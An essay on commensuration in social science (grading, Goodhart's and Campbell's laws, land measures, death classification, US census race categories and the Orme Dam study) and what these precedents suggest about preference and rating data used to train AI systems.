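# Turning values into numbers: precedents in social science for AI value data

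## What commensuration is and what counts as AI value data

Commensuration is the comparison of different things using a common metric. A school commensurates when it reduces a term of essays, lab reports and exams to one average, and a government does so when it compares the value of a new road with that of a wetland in dollars. The definition comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, who complained in 1998 that their discipline had hardly studied such a common process. Mennicken and Espeland (2019) kept the definition in *What's New with Numbers?*, their review of the literature that followed. Companies that build AI systems now commensurate on a large scale. They collect people's judgements about how a chatbot should answer, or about right and wrong, and convert them into scores, which they use to train their models and rank them against other models.

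Grading an essay is a small example of commensuration. A teacher writes that the argument is original, that the second half relies on a single source, and that the essay is clearly better than last month's, then gives it a B. The student, who remembers last month's essay, can act on the comment, but an admissions officer with four thousand files can do little with it. The officer can average the B with a B in chemistry and compare the result with that of an applicant from another state, but can't tell from the B what the student did well or badly.

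American schools made this trade on a national scale. In a 2013 history of grading, Schneider and Hutt argue that grades began as an intimate way for teachers, parents and students to communicate, mainly to inform and instruct. In the late nineteenth century, reformers building a national school system needed marks that distant strangers could read, so that pupils could move between schools and administrators could coordinate them. The new marks lost the nuance of the local context, and they didn't always deliver the uniformity that justified them. Schneider and Hutt cite a 1912 study by Starch and Elliott, which reported that instructors graded high-school work very inconsistently, so essays with the same grade weren't necessarily comparable.

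Quantification means producing and using numbers to describe or judge something, and commensuration is one form of it. Counting need not involve commensuration. A teacher who counts thirty essays treats each as one more essay without comparing their merit. Classifying usually comes before counting, since someone has to decide whether a two-page fragment is an essay. It can also stop at categories that have no order, as when a librarian shelves one book under history and another under chemistry. Pricing is commensuration with money as the metric, but letter grades also put essays on a common scale, without money or a market.

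In practice these operations overlap. Mennicken and Espeland point out that measurement depends on earlier agreement about categories but can also create new ones, for example of race or prosperity. When statisticians combine measurements into an index or a ranking, they produce what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls second-order measurement. A familiar example is the composite score, a single number made by weighting and adding several measures. Such figures circulate far from where the data were first collected, and they look precise even when they are not very precise.

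### Lost context and reactivity

Researchers who study commensuration repeatedly ask what context a measure left out and how it changed what it measured.

This loss of context is called decontextualisation. It removes local detail from a judgement so that strangers can use and add up the results, and it isn't a fault in itself. *The Sociology of Quantification*, a 2018 review by Berman and Hirschman, describes how the anthropologist Dawn Nafus began studying self-tracking devices as a sceptic, then felt chastened when a colleague reminded her that people with diabetes may depend on their glucose readings to stay alive. For that purpose, a single number is what they need. Whether a loss of context does harm depends on which details were removed and who needed them later.

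Reactivity is change in people or institutions that happens because someone measures them. Espeland and the sociologist Michael Sauder made the term central in a 2007 study of American law school rankings, where they traced it to self-fulfilling prophecies and commensuration. It covers much more than cheating. A student who avoids a hard course to protect a grade average breaks no rule, but the average has still changed what the student learns. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder 2021), an interview with both researchers, Espeland said that the concept still captured these interactions but underplayed how numbers help produce the very thing they measure. Grade averages are an example, since students had none to protect until schools began to calculate them.

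Two much-quoted laws describe what happens when people use a number for control or reward. Goodhart's law dates from a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each had tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen aggregates had fared worst. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist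 Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social programmes, proposed that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Campbell admitted that his evidence for this law was mostly anecdotal. One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors, whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores, taught the answers to items on the final test. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that Campbell's law arguably came first, and that later writers have stretched Goodhart's so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous. As first stated, Goodhart's law concerns a number that stops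 being informative, while Campbell's adds that the underlying activity, in this case teaching, gets worse as well.

### Where the research came from

Several of the first scholars to study the history and sociology of statistics had produced statistics for a living. Alain Desrosières and Laurent Thévenot were administrators at INSEE, the French national statistics institute, when they were assigned to update its social and professional categories. According to Mennicken and Espeland, the work made them curious about where such categories come from. With colleagues including the sociologist Luc Boltanski, they founded a French school of research on the practical decisions behind official figures, especially how categories are created and coded.

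An international group that formed in Bielefeld, Germany, in 1982 studied similar questions through the history of probability. Its circle included the philosopher Ian Hacking, who described an "avalanche of printed numbers" in the early nineteenth century, and the historian Theodore Porter. Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argued that officials adopt strict numerical rules largely when outsiders distrust their judgement. Berman and Hirschman found that it is the one book everyone in the area cites. In Britain, accounting scholars around Anthony Hopwood had been questioning whether company accounts are a purely technical record. Hopwood founded their journal, *Accounting, Organizations and Society*, in 1976.

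American sociologists came to the subject late. Espeland recalled in the 2021 interview that most sociologists wanted to know how to quantify better, and that she found her colleagues mainly in the history of science, accounting and science studies. It was easier to interest academics in rankings, because rankings affected them. But several people at law schools called the project fantastic and then said that she and Sauder could not study *their* school.

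Research on quantification has grown considerably since then. Berman and Hirschman searched Google Scholar for the phrase "sociology of quantification" and got nine results for all the years through 2007, then 448 for the following decade. These counts mostly track the spread of the label, and much of the work by Desrosières, Porter and Hopwood predates it, so the research itself surely grew less steeply. Berman and Hirschman called this work "a genre, not a subfield", with no general claims or common theoretical language, and no agreement on whether algorithms count as quantification. The studies were united by shared questions about what shapes the production of numbers, when numbers make a difference, how societies should govern them, and how scholars should study them.

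Berman and Hirschman draw on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how the United Nations and the US State Department made human rights indicators. The experts there could collect little new data, so existing data largely determined what they could measure. Merry calls this "data inertia". Berman and Hirschman add that the choices people fight over while constructing a number tend to become invisible once the number is established and used elsewhere.

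The reviewers disagree about what should come next. Berman and Hirschman thought the area badly needed synthesis. A year later, Mennicken and Espeland reviewed work on administration, democratic rule, economics and personal life, and warned against unifying accounts because the formality and political uses of quantification vary so much between settings. Their caution applies to any attempt to carry findings from one domain into a new one.

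Later reviews have widened the scope. In 2022 Di Fiore and colleagues discussed metrics, ratings, mathematical models and algorithms together, hoping that researchers in the separate disciplines would talk to each other. *Toward New Organizational Sociology of Quantification* criticises the dominant view in research on organisations, which treats quantification as an "interloper", a new actor that enters a field, makes a business of measuring it and changes its institutions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Measurement Imperative*, Mirza and González-Bailón argue that social scientists need measurement more than ever, partly to identify the domains that nobody should reduce to quantities.

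### The kinds of value data

Value data are recorded human judgements, preferences or statements of value that developers use to train or evaluate AI systems. They differ mainly in elicitation, the procedure used to get a judgement from a person, including the wording, the options and the setting.

A preference label records that a rater chose one AI response over another. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers on human feedback and language models. They found that raters usually compare two responses, though some studies show them four or as many as nine. Most studies give raters no way to answer that none of the responses is good, which Kirk and colleagues consider a particular problem when the question is about harm. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises the more basic objection that preference data are a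 reliable guide only if people have a preference between any two options. It argues that they may have none when the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them or that someone refuses on principle to trade them off.

To produce a rating, a rater judges one response at a time, answering yes or no or picking a point on a scale for a quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness. A rating is like the B on the essay, whereas a preference label is like a judgement that one essay is better than another. Some researchers also collect the equivalent of the teacher's comment by asking raters to explain what is wrong with a response, edit it, or write a model answer of their own. For other datasets, researchers don't recruit raters but take existing posts and votes from sites such as Reddit, whose users don't know they are serving as raters.

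In moral-judgement surveys, people assess conduct, not necessarily a chatbot's responses. They might be asked whether it was wrong for someone to break a promise to a friend to help a stranger. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Developers can use these answers to train a model to predict moral judgements, or to check how closely a model's own answers match those of a given population.

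Some AI value data consists of written values and principles. These can be open-ended statements from members of the public about how AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied statements like these and found that people defined even truthfulness, an apparently uncontroversial value, in conflicting ways. That disagreement would not show up if people only ticked a box marked "truthful". Other written data consists of lists of principles that a developer adopts as a "constitution" for its model. In Anthropic's version, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, people write the principles, and an AI model uses them to judge responses and produce the labels.

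Preference data dominate the research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and concluded that 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% start from principles. About 90% treat values as measurable, yet 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by "values". The high share for preferences was likely from the outset, because Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works on learning from human preferences. Pairs of readers coding the same paper agreed 89% of the time on whether it treats values as measurable and 75% of the time on whether it defines them, but only about half the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing.

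It is often unclear whose judgements these are. In the same review, 91% of the papers name no specific group of people whose values a model should follow. Only 29 of the 94 give the number of raters, which is usually under a hundred. Almost all the studies that Kirk and colleagues examined hired crowdworkers through online labour platforms and data-labelling firms. In at least 13, the researchers did part of the work themselves, such as writing the starting questions or the constitution.

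### How a language model learns from human feedback

A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict how text continues. That alone does not make it helpful or safe, so developers train it further on human judgements, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual process, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, developers take a trained model, which they may first have tuned on examples of good answers, and have it produce several responses to each of many prompts. Asked for a resignation letter, it might write a blunt one and a warm one. Raters pick the response they prefer, and their choices are recorded as preference labels. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses raters favoured, so that the gap between two scores reflects the odds that a rater would choose one response over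 the other. The reward model can then score any response, including responses to prompts that no rater saw. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes the outcome as a compression of human preferences into a single number for universal use, and notes that this assumes people share an underlying intuition that statistics can recover.

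Developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Many teams have replaced some or all of their human raters with other language models because they consider people slow, expensive or unreliable judges of their own preferences. Smart and colleagues call this trend "alignment without humans".

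## Land measures, censuses and causes of death: how governments made local facts comparable

Long before anyone collected preference labels, governments wanted local knowledge in a form that a distant office could add up. They wanted to know how much land a village held, who lived there and what they died of. Villagers could usually answer in more detail than the office could use, so officials had to choose which details to keep.

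### From the hide to the acre

In early medieval England, a hide was the amount of land that would support a family. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses it as an example in *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Nguyen found the example in Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, which draws on the work of Witold Kula, a Polish historian of weights and measures.

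A hide was the amount of land that could support a family, so a hide of good river land could be far smaller than a hide of stony hillside. To decide how many hides a valley held, an assessor had to know how fertile the soil was, how many fish and deer there were, and how much these might change in a drought. Anyone who heard that a farm measured two hides knew roughly how many people it could feed, which was often what they most needed to know.

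An acre is a fixed area of 4,840 square yards. A surveyor can measure land in acres without local knowledge, and a second surveyor will get nearly the same figure. An official who has never seen the province can then total its acres, compare the total with last year's and set a tax per acre. But the total doesn't show whether anyone could live on the land. To recover some of that information, a tax office has to collect other data, such as soil grades.

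Nguyen writes that societies tend to switch from hides to acres when large, centralised bureaucracies replace local government. The English history is a little more complicated, because kings taxed by the hide for generations. By the time of Domesday Book, the royal survey of 1086, an estate's number of hides was largely a tax assessment, which the king could lower as a favour whatever the land produced. The acre also started as a measure of work, roughly the land a team of oxen could plough in a day, and governments fixed its size later.

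Fixed measures helped peasants as well as officials. Kula showed that local measures gave power to whoever controlled them. A lord who collected rent in bushels of grain could take more by enlarging the basket, or by demanding that tenants heap it instead of filling it level. When French communities drew up lists of grievances for the king in 1789, many asked for a single system of weights and measures, because peasants wanted measures that their lord couldn't change.

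Nguyen concludes from cases like the hide that decontextualisation is a trade-off built into all data, which lose context and nuance in becoming portable. How much they lose depends on the audience. Specialists in forensic medicine can leave a good deal unexplained in data they make for each other because they share a training, but people who make data for the general public can assume almost no shared background.

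In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that a government can tax, conscript or vaccinate people only if it can identify them and their property. States therefore try to make society "legible", for example by imposing permanent surnames and land registers. The results, which Scott called state simplifications, record only what interests officials, in a standard written form that clerks can aggregate. In many villages, one family had the right to grow crops on a field and others had the right to graze animals there after the harvest. A land register typically had room for only one owner per plot, and once courts and tax collectors relied on the register, the other families' rights became hard to defend.

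Scott's best-known example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where foresters began to record a forest as a volume of saleable timber and left out the fodder, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers took from it. Later foresters planted forests to match these records, often with Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, but the next often did badly, partly because the soil had depended on the undergrowth and mixed species that the foresters had cleared. Nguyen's trade-off concerns detail lost from a record, but these foresters also removed from the land what their records had left out.

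Scott did not think simplification was enough to cause a disaster. The worst cases in his book also involved planners with great faith in scientific design, a state prepared to use force, and a population too weak to resist. Governments also need simplified records to run vaccination campaigns.

### Distrust and mechanical objectivity

Strict measures also limit the officials who use them, and Porter wanted to know why officials accept this. Florin and Porter revisited the argument of *Trust in Numbers* in conversations that began in 2017 for the magazine *Triple Canopy*. Porter said that accountants and engineers, left to themselves, would use their expertise flexibly and make exceptions where these seemed necessary, but that they gave up this freedom when sceptical outsiders criticised them. Accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility that allowed doctors, at least until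 recently, to depart from a rule.

The book compares state engineers in nineteenth-century France with the US Army Corps of Engineers. The French engineers belonged to a secure elite and kept considerable freedom to interpret the costs and benefits they calculated. The Corps had to defend its dams and harbours against rival agencies and suspicious members of Congress, and during the twentieth century it adopted increasingly detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits.

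Such rules provide what Porter calls mechanical objectivity, meaning that anyone with the right training can repeat a procedure and get about the same result. In a line that Nguyen quotes, Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Mechanical objectivity is different from accuracy, as Nguyen shows with the legal limit for drink-driving, a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Some people are impaired below that level and others only above it, so an observer who knew a driver well might judge better. But any police officer with a breathalyser can apply the limit, and the driver can't accuse the officer of favouritism.

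Nguyen also cites a case from the sociologist Jennifer Lena that fits Porter's argument closely. When Congress became worried about nepotism and corruption in grants from the National Endowment for the Arts, it imposed accountability based on ticket sales. Ticket sales are a poor guide to whether a play is original, but a member of Congress who knows nothing about theatre can check them.

The historian Lorraine Daston, whom Nguyen also cites, gives another reason for adopting strict rules. She traces many of them to employers who wanted to replace highly trained specialists with cheaper workers who could follow explicit instructions. Daston adds that such instructions work well only as long as conditions don't change much.

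Porter's later research on insane asylums also complicates the argument. A French law of 1838 expanded public access to asylums, and a few doctors soon had hundreds or thousands of patients. They filled large books with standard tables of diagnoses and apparent causes, partly because they could cure few patients and hoped to prevent new cases. In 1867 the inspector-general of asylums published tables meant to standardise these records nationally. Doctors who objected more often defended what was distinctive about their institution and its categories than the individuality of the patient. The Franco-Prussian War ended the scheme in 1870. Porter attributes this record-keeping to the number of patients and the search for causes, and hardly mentions public distrust. Distrust probably explains why officials stick to rigid rules in a public dispute better than it explains why they start counting.

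### Causes of death

Governments use a worldwide list, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), to code causes of death, among other things. Without a shared list, they could not add or compare figures from different offices. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the informatics scholar Geoffrey Bowker and the sociologist Susan Leigh Star examined the ICD and found that its level of detail varied widely.

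Nguyen takes the example of falls from them. The ICD had separate categories for falls from playground equipment, a chair, a wheelchair, a bed and a commode. Falls in natural surroundings had only two categories, one for cliffs and a catch-all that put embankments, haystacks and trees together. If one farmer fell from a haystack and another from a tree, a clerk would enter the same code for both, so someone with only the national totals could not tell whether haystacks were becoming more dangerous.

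Bowker and Star concluded that the ICD's categories reflected more concern with accidents in urban, industrial surroundings than in rural ones. Nguyen goes further and proposes that every classification system represents some group's interests, and that where its categories are fine or coarse often reveals whose. The categories for falls don't establish this general claim on their own. A committee with no preference for towns might still have given the most categories to the most frequent falls, and frail people in hospitals and nursing homes often fall from beds, wheelchairs and commodes. To tell whether preference or frequency explains the categories, a researcher would want separate counts of rural falls, which the coarse category doesn't provide. A group that gets only a coarse category therefore lacks the figures it would need to argue for a finer one.

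Some of the coarseness came from practical limits. According to Bowker and Star, early mortality records could not contain more causes of death than the standard form had lines. Adding a cause meant persuading hundreds of national offices to change their forms, an obstacle similar to the data inertia that Merry found in human rights indicators. Even so, the list has changed. The tenth revision of the ICD has a separate code for falls from trees, though it still groups falls from haystacks under "other" falls. The eleventh revision, in effect since 2022, allows coders to attach further codes for details such as the object involved.

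Bowker and Star worried that people who use the data would forget that someone invented the categories for a purpose, and would begin to treat them as natural. They did not object to discarding detail in itself.

### Race and ethnicity in the US census

People care how officials classify them. The US government has asked about race in every census since 1790. Since 1977 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, has set standard categories for all federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) describes the original standards and two revisions.

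| Standards | Minimum categories | How people answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White. Separately, Hispanic origin or not | One race each. People of mixed background go under the category that best reflects how their community sees them |
| 1997 | American Indian or Alaska Native; Asian; Black or African American; Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander; White. Separately, Hispanic or Latino or not | People preferably identify themselves, and may choose more than one race |
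| 2024 | The five racial categories of 1997, plus Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African | One combined question with more than one answer allowed. Agencies collect detailed categories by default |

Nguyen complains that the census categories erase the differences between Korean, Chinese, Filipino and Khmer people by putting them all under "Asian". That is true of the minimum categories, but the 2020 census form had separate boxes for several Asian groups, including Chinese, Filipino and Korean, and a space to write in others. Much of this detail disappears only later, when an agency publishes or uses just the broad category.

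A fixed list also loses information about people who can't find themselves on it. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) explains that Hispanic, Middle Eastern and North African respondents regularly ticked "some other race", so researchers couldn't tell who lived where or how a policy affected them. In an experiment alongside the 2010 census, people were more likely to answer a single question combining race and Hispanic origin than two separate ones. These findings were among the reasons for the 2024 revision.

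Categories can also change how people see themselves. In "Making Up People" (1986), Ian Hacking argued that some kinds of people come into being together with the categories for them. Once officials or experts name a kind of person, people can identify with the name, resist it or organise around it. Their behaviour changes, and the experts may then have to revise the category. Hacking later called this a looping effect. It resembles reactivity, but classification alone can set it off, before anyone is scored.

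The sociologist G. Cristina Mora has traced how activists, census officials and Spanish-language broadcasters promoted the category "Hispanic" from the 1970s, each for their own reasons. Before that, Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cuban Americans had mostly organised separately. The category helped to create a national constituency, as Hacking would predict. Yet many of the same people went on ticking "some other race" for decades, so the government can't make people adopt whatever categories it prints. In contrast, the government agreed to add the Middle Eastern or North African category only after advocates had campaigned for it for years.

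The political dispute over the 2024 standards partly concerns this power to create constituencies. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current OMB director, Russell Vought, attacked the standards in May 2026, arguing that the more finely the government divides the population, "the more grievances can be generated". Supporters reply that finer categories help researchers find and document problems that already exist. Both could be right, since a category can reveal an existing harm and also give people a name to organise under.

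The 2024 standards are formally in effect for now, but much of the government has yet to apply them. OMB (2024) required agencies to submit action plans by September 2025. OMB (2025) moved that deadline to March 2026, and OMB (2026) moved it to March 2027. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that agencies now have until September 2029, six months longer than before, to update their data collections.

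In 2024 the Census Bureau planned to use the combined question in the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, and in the 2030 census. In May 2026 it announced that the survey would keep to the 1997 standards. In September the administration proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The proposed rule, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), describes race as an immaterial personal characteristic and argues that the count should be "colorblind". The public comment period closed on 2 November with 149,928 comments, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition that criticises the rule. The bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later, and NPR expects legal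 challenges.

### What public numbers let people prove

Officials calculate a group's death rate by dividing the number of deaths recorded on death certificates by the group's population in the census. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports a warning from Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*, that without census data on race, the population figures used to calculate birth, death and disease rates would deteriorate, and most other surveys would lose a benchmark for checking their samples. Without those data, a health department could record race on every death certificate and still not know reliably whether one group was dying at a higher rate than another.

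Groups with little power often depend on such comparisons. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that reliable census data are critical to its voting rights work, from investigating complaints to winning in court. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped create the 2024 standards, told Talking Points Memo that federal data had shown fewer people in Black and Latino communities receiving food assistance than their eligibility would suggest. No family could have discovered this from its own experience. The broad categories did not show why, but Maury-Fox thought more detailed ones might, for example if particular groups faced a language barrier.

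Numerical rules can also protect people from officials. Porter asked Florin to consider a welfare system in which a few individuals award benefits according to their own sense of need. Even without ill will, they might respond to the suffering of people near them, and applicants they saw as different would be especially likely to lose out. Rule-bound calculation, Porter said, "enforces a kind of equality", although professionals can still have some discretion. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny* (2024), a mostly sympathetic reply to Nguyen, makes a similar point about age limits. Some fifteen-year-olds are wiser than some adults of forty-five, but a society that wants to treat citizens equally has to set the limit somewhere.

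Nguyen accepts much of this. *The Limits of Data* calls public transparency a powerful tool against bias and corruption, and acknowledges that relying on local experts can allow corruption. The same data can serve opposite purposes. Civil rights lawyers use census data on race to challenge voting districts they consider discriminatory, and political mapmakers use it to draw districts that maximise their own side's advantage.

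### Whether the loss is inherent or a matter of cost

Nguyen argues that the loss of context is inherent in data, not a result of bad policy. This is certainly right for part of the loss. A total counts everyone in a category as the same. If a table lists 300 Asian residents in a town, they might all be Korean or half of them might be Khmer, and no amount of computing power can determine which from the table. Some context, such as what a teacher and a student both remember from class, is never recorded.

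Finer categories also make statistics less reliable because each group is smaller. Suppose a county has 40 Khmer residents, two of whom die in one year. A third death would raise the death rate by half, so the rate would be a poor measure of the group's health, and publishing it could reveal who had died. Frequent changes to the categories also make it harder to compare one year with another. Agencies would face these problems even if collecting and storing data cost nothing.

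Much of the remaining loss of detail depends on what it costs to process answers. Nguyen imagines a census form on which everyone describes their racial identity in their own words, and says there would be no easy way to aggregate the answers. But the Census Bureau already processes written answers. It assigns a numeric code to each response to the race and ethnicity question, and has asked the public to comment on its list of codes (Census Bureau 2024). Somebody still has to decide which answers belong together, but can do so after people have replied. If the bureau keeps the original words, it can sort them again when the list turns out to be inadequate, which it can't do if it only recorded which box someone ticked.

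Other institutions collect free text and then do nothing with it. When Nguyen enters students' grades, the university's database has a small blank box where he can explain why a grade is misleading. But the system averages only the grades, and little sign of the notes remains by the time senior administrators see the figures. Written text can be turned into counts, however. In the United States, ICD codes for overdose deaths grouped fentanyl with other synthetic opioids. In 2016, researchers at the National Center for Health Statistics and the Food and Drug Administration published counts of the individual drugs, after searching the words that doctors, coroners and medical examiners had written on death certificates. The method could find a drug only if the certificate named it.

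Notes beside grades would be harder to use, because teachers aren't all answering the same question. An administrator could find out how many notes mention illness by paying someone to read them or having a language model sort them. But a note saying that a student nearly left after a parent's death, and then wrote the best essay of the year, would probably just be counted under "family circumstances". Someone deciding about that student would have to read the note to use the rest of it.

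## The Orme Dam study: scoring a people's tie to their land

Land registers and death certificates record facts, though officials choose which ones. In the late 1970s, planners at the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the western states, tried to record values as well. They were comparing plans to store water for central Arizona and protect Phoenix from floods. One plan would have forced the Yavapai of the Fort McDowell Reservation, a small Native American community, off their land. To compare that plan with the others on a common scale, the planners needed a number for the loss.

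Wendy Espeland, one of the two sociologists who defined commensuration, worked on the study for a year as a social analyst. She also did fieldwork on the reservation, interviewed participants and searched the bureau's archives. *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland, 1994) describes how the study treated the Yavapai, and her book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) gives a longer account. She largely sided with the study's Yavapai critics.

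### The dam and the environmental law

Since the 1940s the bureau had wanted to build Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, east of Phoenix. The dam would store Colorado River water delivered by the Central Arizona Project, a planned system of canals and pumps. It would also hold back floods, and Phoenix developers liked it because they could then build along the riverbed.

The reservoir would have covered most of the reservation, a strip of about four miles by ten with some 350 residents. The army had already driven the Yavapai from their land in February 1875, when soldiers marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles to an Apache reservation at San Carlos. Many died on the way. Some of the survivors and their children later returned. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt gave them a small part of their old territory and promised that nobody would force them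 off it again.

According to Espeland, the bureau studied and promoted the dam for about thirty years and never acknowledged in its reports that the Yavapai were relevant to the decision. Congress did mention them in the 1968 act that authorised the dam, now part of the U.S. Code (1968). The act required the secretary of the interior to offer the Fort McDowell community "fair market value" for its land, and it offered the community the right to run recreational facilities on the shore of the new reservoir. It treated the Yavapai as owners to be compensated but gave them no say in whether to build the dam.

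The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) changed their position. It requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before doing anything likely to significantly affect the environment. The agency has to compare several alternatives, including doing nothing, and show that it involved the public. NEPA doesn't require agencies to put the alternatives on a single scale, but it directs them to take account of "presently unquantified" values. Espeland writes that this set off a surge of research on how to quantify those values, though it could have led to more description in words instead.

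The bureau's first impact statement on the Central Arizona Project, in 1972, still left out the Yavapai. A 1976 statement on Orme Dam included them in a part written by outside consultants. The consultants reasoned that because the Yavapai had lived through earlier removals, their culture must have strong "survival elements" and they would probably survive another. The statement helped prompt organised opposition on the reservation, and the bureau later withdrew it. In a 1976 referendum, the community voted by about two to one against selling its land.

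According to the Bureau of Reclamation's history of the project, President Jimmy Carter recommended dropping the dam in 1977, partly because alternatives would do less environmental, social and cultural harm. Congress agreed to withhold the money but refused to cancel the authorisation. Over the next three years, floods destroyed most of the bridges in Phoenix, and many residents wanted the dam again. The bureau hoped that a new study, begun in 1978, would settle the matter.

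### Three scoring exercises

The people in charge of the study were mostly planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts whom the bureau had hired because of NEPA. Espeland calls them the New Guard, to distinguish them from the Old Guard of engineers who had championed the dam for decades. The bureau had often left out information that was hard to quantify or that counted against a dam. The New Guard believed that a formal decision model would prevent this and ensure that the public's preferences affected the result. They also thought it would help the bureau defend its decision in court and before a distrustful public, a motive that fits Porter's account of why officials adopt strict numerical rules.

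Federal planning standards also required planners to evaluate a water project in four "accounts": national economic development, regional economic development, environmental quality and social well-being. A summary of these standards is reprinted in *Public Involvement Techniques* (Creighton, Delli Priscoli and Dunning, 1998), a collection of papers for the US Army Corps of Engineers. Another paper in the collection describes the cost-benefit analysis of the 1950s and 1960s as the product of one value system among several, not a scientific procedure. It adds that planners who know a project will flood 200 acres still have to find out whether people consider that acceptable. The New Guard therefore belonged to a profession that had already criticised pricing everything in dollars.

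The study still included a cost-benefit analysis, in which economists put a price on the effects of each plan. They used a market price for the reservation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Orme dam and the Yavapai* (1981) reported that the land's fair market value had been about $33 million in 1973, or $75,000 per person, and had since doubled.

For the public values assessment, planners used a multi-attribute trade-off scheme. In this type of method, analysts describe each plan by several attributes, such as its cost and the flood protection it provides. They ask people how much of one attribute they would give up to get more of another, and use the answers to calculate a weight for each attribute. They then combine the weights with ratings of the plans to give each plan a numerical score for how well it fits the preferences of a person or group.

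Sociologists and other analysts also drew up a "Social Well Being Account". For each plan, they rated and weighted every social impact, then added up the results to get a single number for the total. The forced removal of the Yavapai went into the same sum as relief from flooding and the relocation of a small number of non-Indian residents.

An example with invented numbers shows how a weighted score compares two plans. Suppose planners rate each plan from 0 to 100 on three criteria, where 100 is best, and choose weights that add up to one.

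| Criterion | Weight | Dam on the reservation | Dam on another river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood protection | 0.5 | 90 | 60 |
| Low cost | 0.3 | 70 | 60 |
| Effect on the community | 0.2 | 10 | 90 |
| **Weighted score** | | **68** | **66** |

The dam on the reservation scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 68. It scores 16 points lower than the other dam for its effect on the community, but 15 higher for flood protection and 3 higher for cost, so it wins by two. With this kind of formula, a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for any loss on another. If planners believe some losses rule a plan out, they have to state that as a separate rule.

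### Why history cancels out

Suppose an analyst adds a fourth criterion for the wrongs that the Yavapai have already suffered. The march of 1875 happened regardless of which dam the government builds, so both plans get the same rating, say 20. With a weight of 0.5, the new criterion adds ten points to each plan, bringing the scores to 78 and 76. The dam on the reservation still scores two points higher.

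This happens with any weight. If *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *a* and *b* are the two plans' ratings on it, the criterion adds *w*(*a* − *b*) to the difference between their scores, which is zero when the ratings are equal. If the analyst rescales the weights to add up to one again, the gap between the plans shrinks, but the same plan still scores higher.

Espeland points out that the bureau's framework compared the future conditions that each plan would cause, so it left out past events, which are the same under every plan. Leaving out the past is often sensible. Someone deciding whether to move house should ignore the rent already paid, since moving won't bring it back. But for the Yavapai, their history was why losing this land would be different from an ordinary relocation. Losing it would also mean betraying ancestors who had fought to keep it. Espeland writes that many residents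 felt that leaving out this history made their removal look more like the relocation of white households than it was.

The omission also hid why the reservation was poor. For decades the government had refused to help develop land it expected to flood, and the dam's supporters then argued that the Yavapai were wasting the land. Dan Shaffer, the tribe's economic planner, told The Christian Science Monitor that this had become "sort of a self-fulfilling prophecy".

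History could still affect the result through the weights. Espeland reports that the analysts who wrote the 1981 social assessment briefly described the earlier removals and used them to justify giving the land a large weight. In the invented example, moving 0.1 of the weight from flood protection to the community reverses the result, and the dam on the other river wins by 69 to 60. But a reader who sees only a weight of 0.3 can't tell whether it reflects the march of 1875, the distress of people living there now or a guess. The historical account appeared only in a final report that few people received, and the impact statement didn't mention it.

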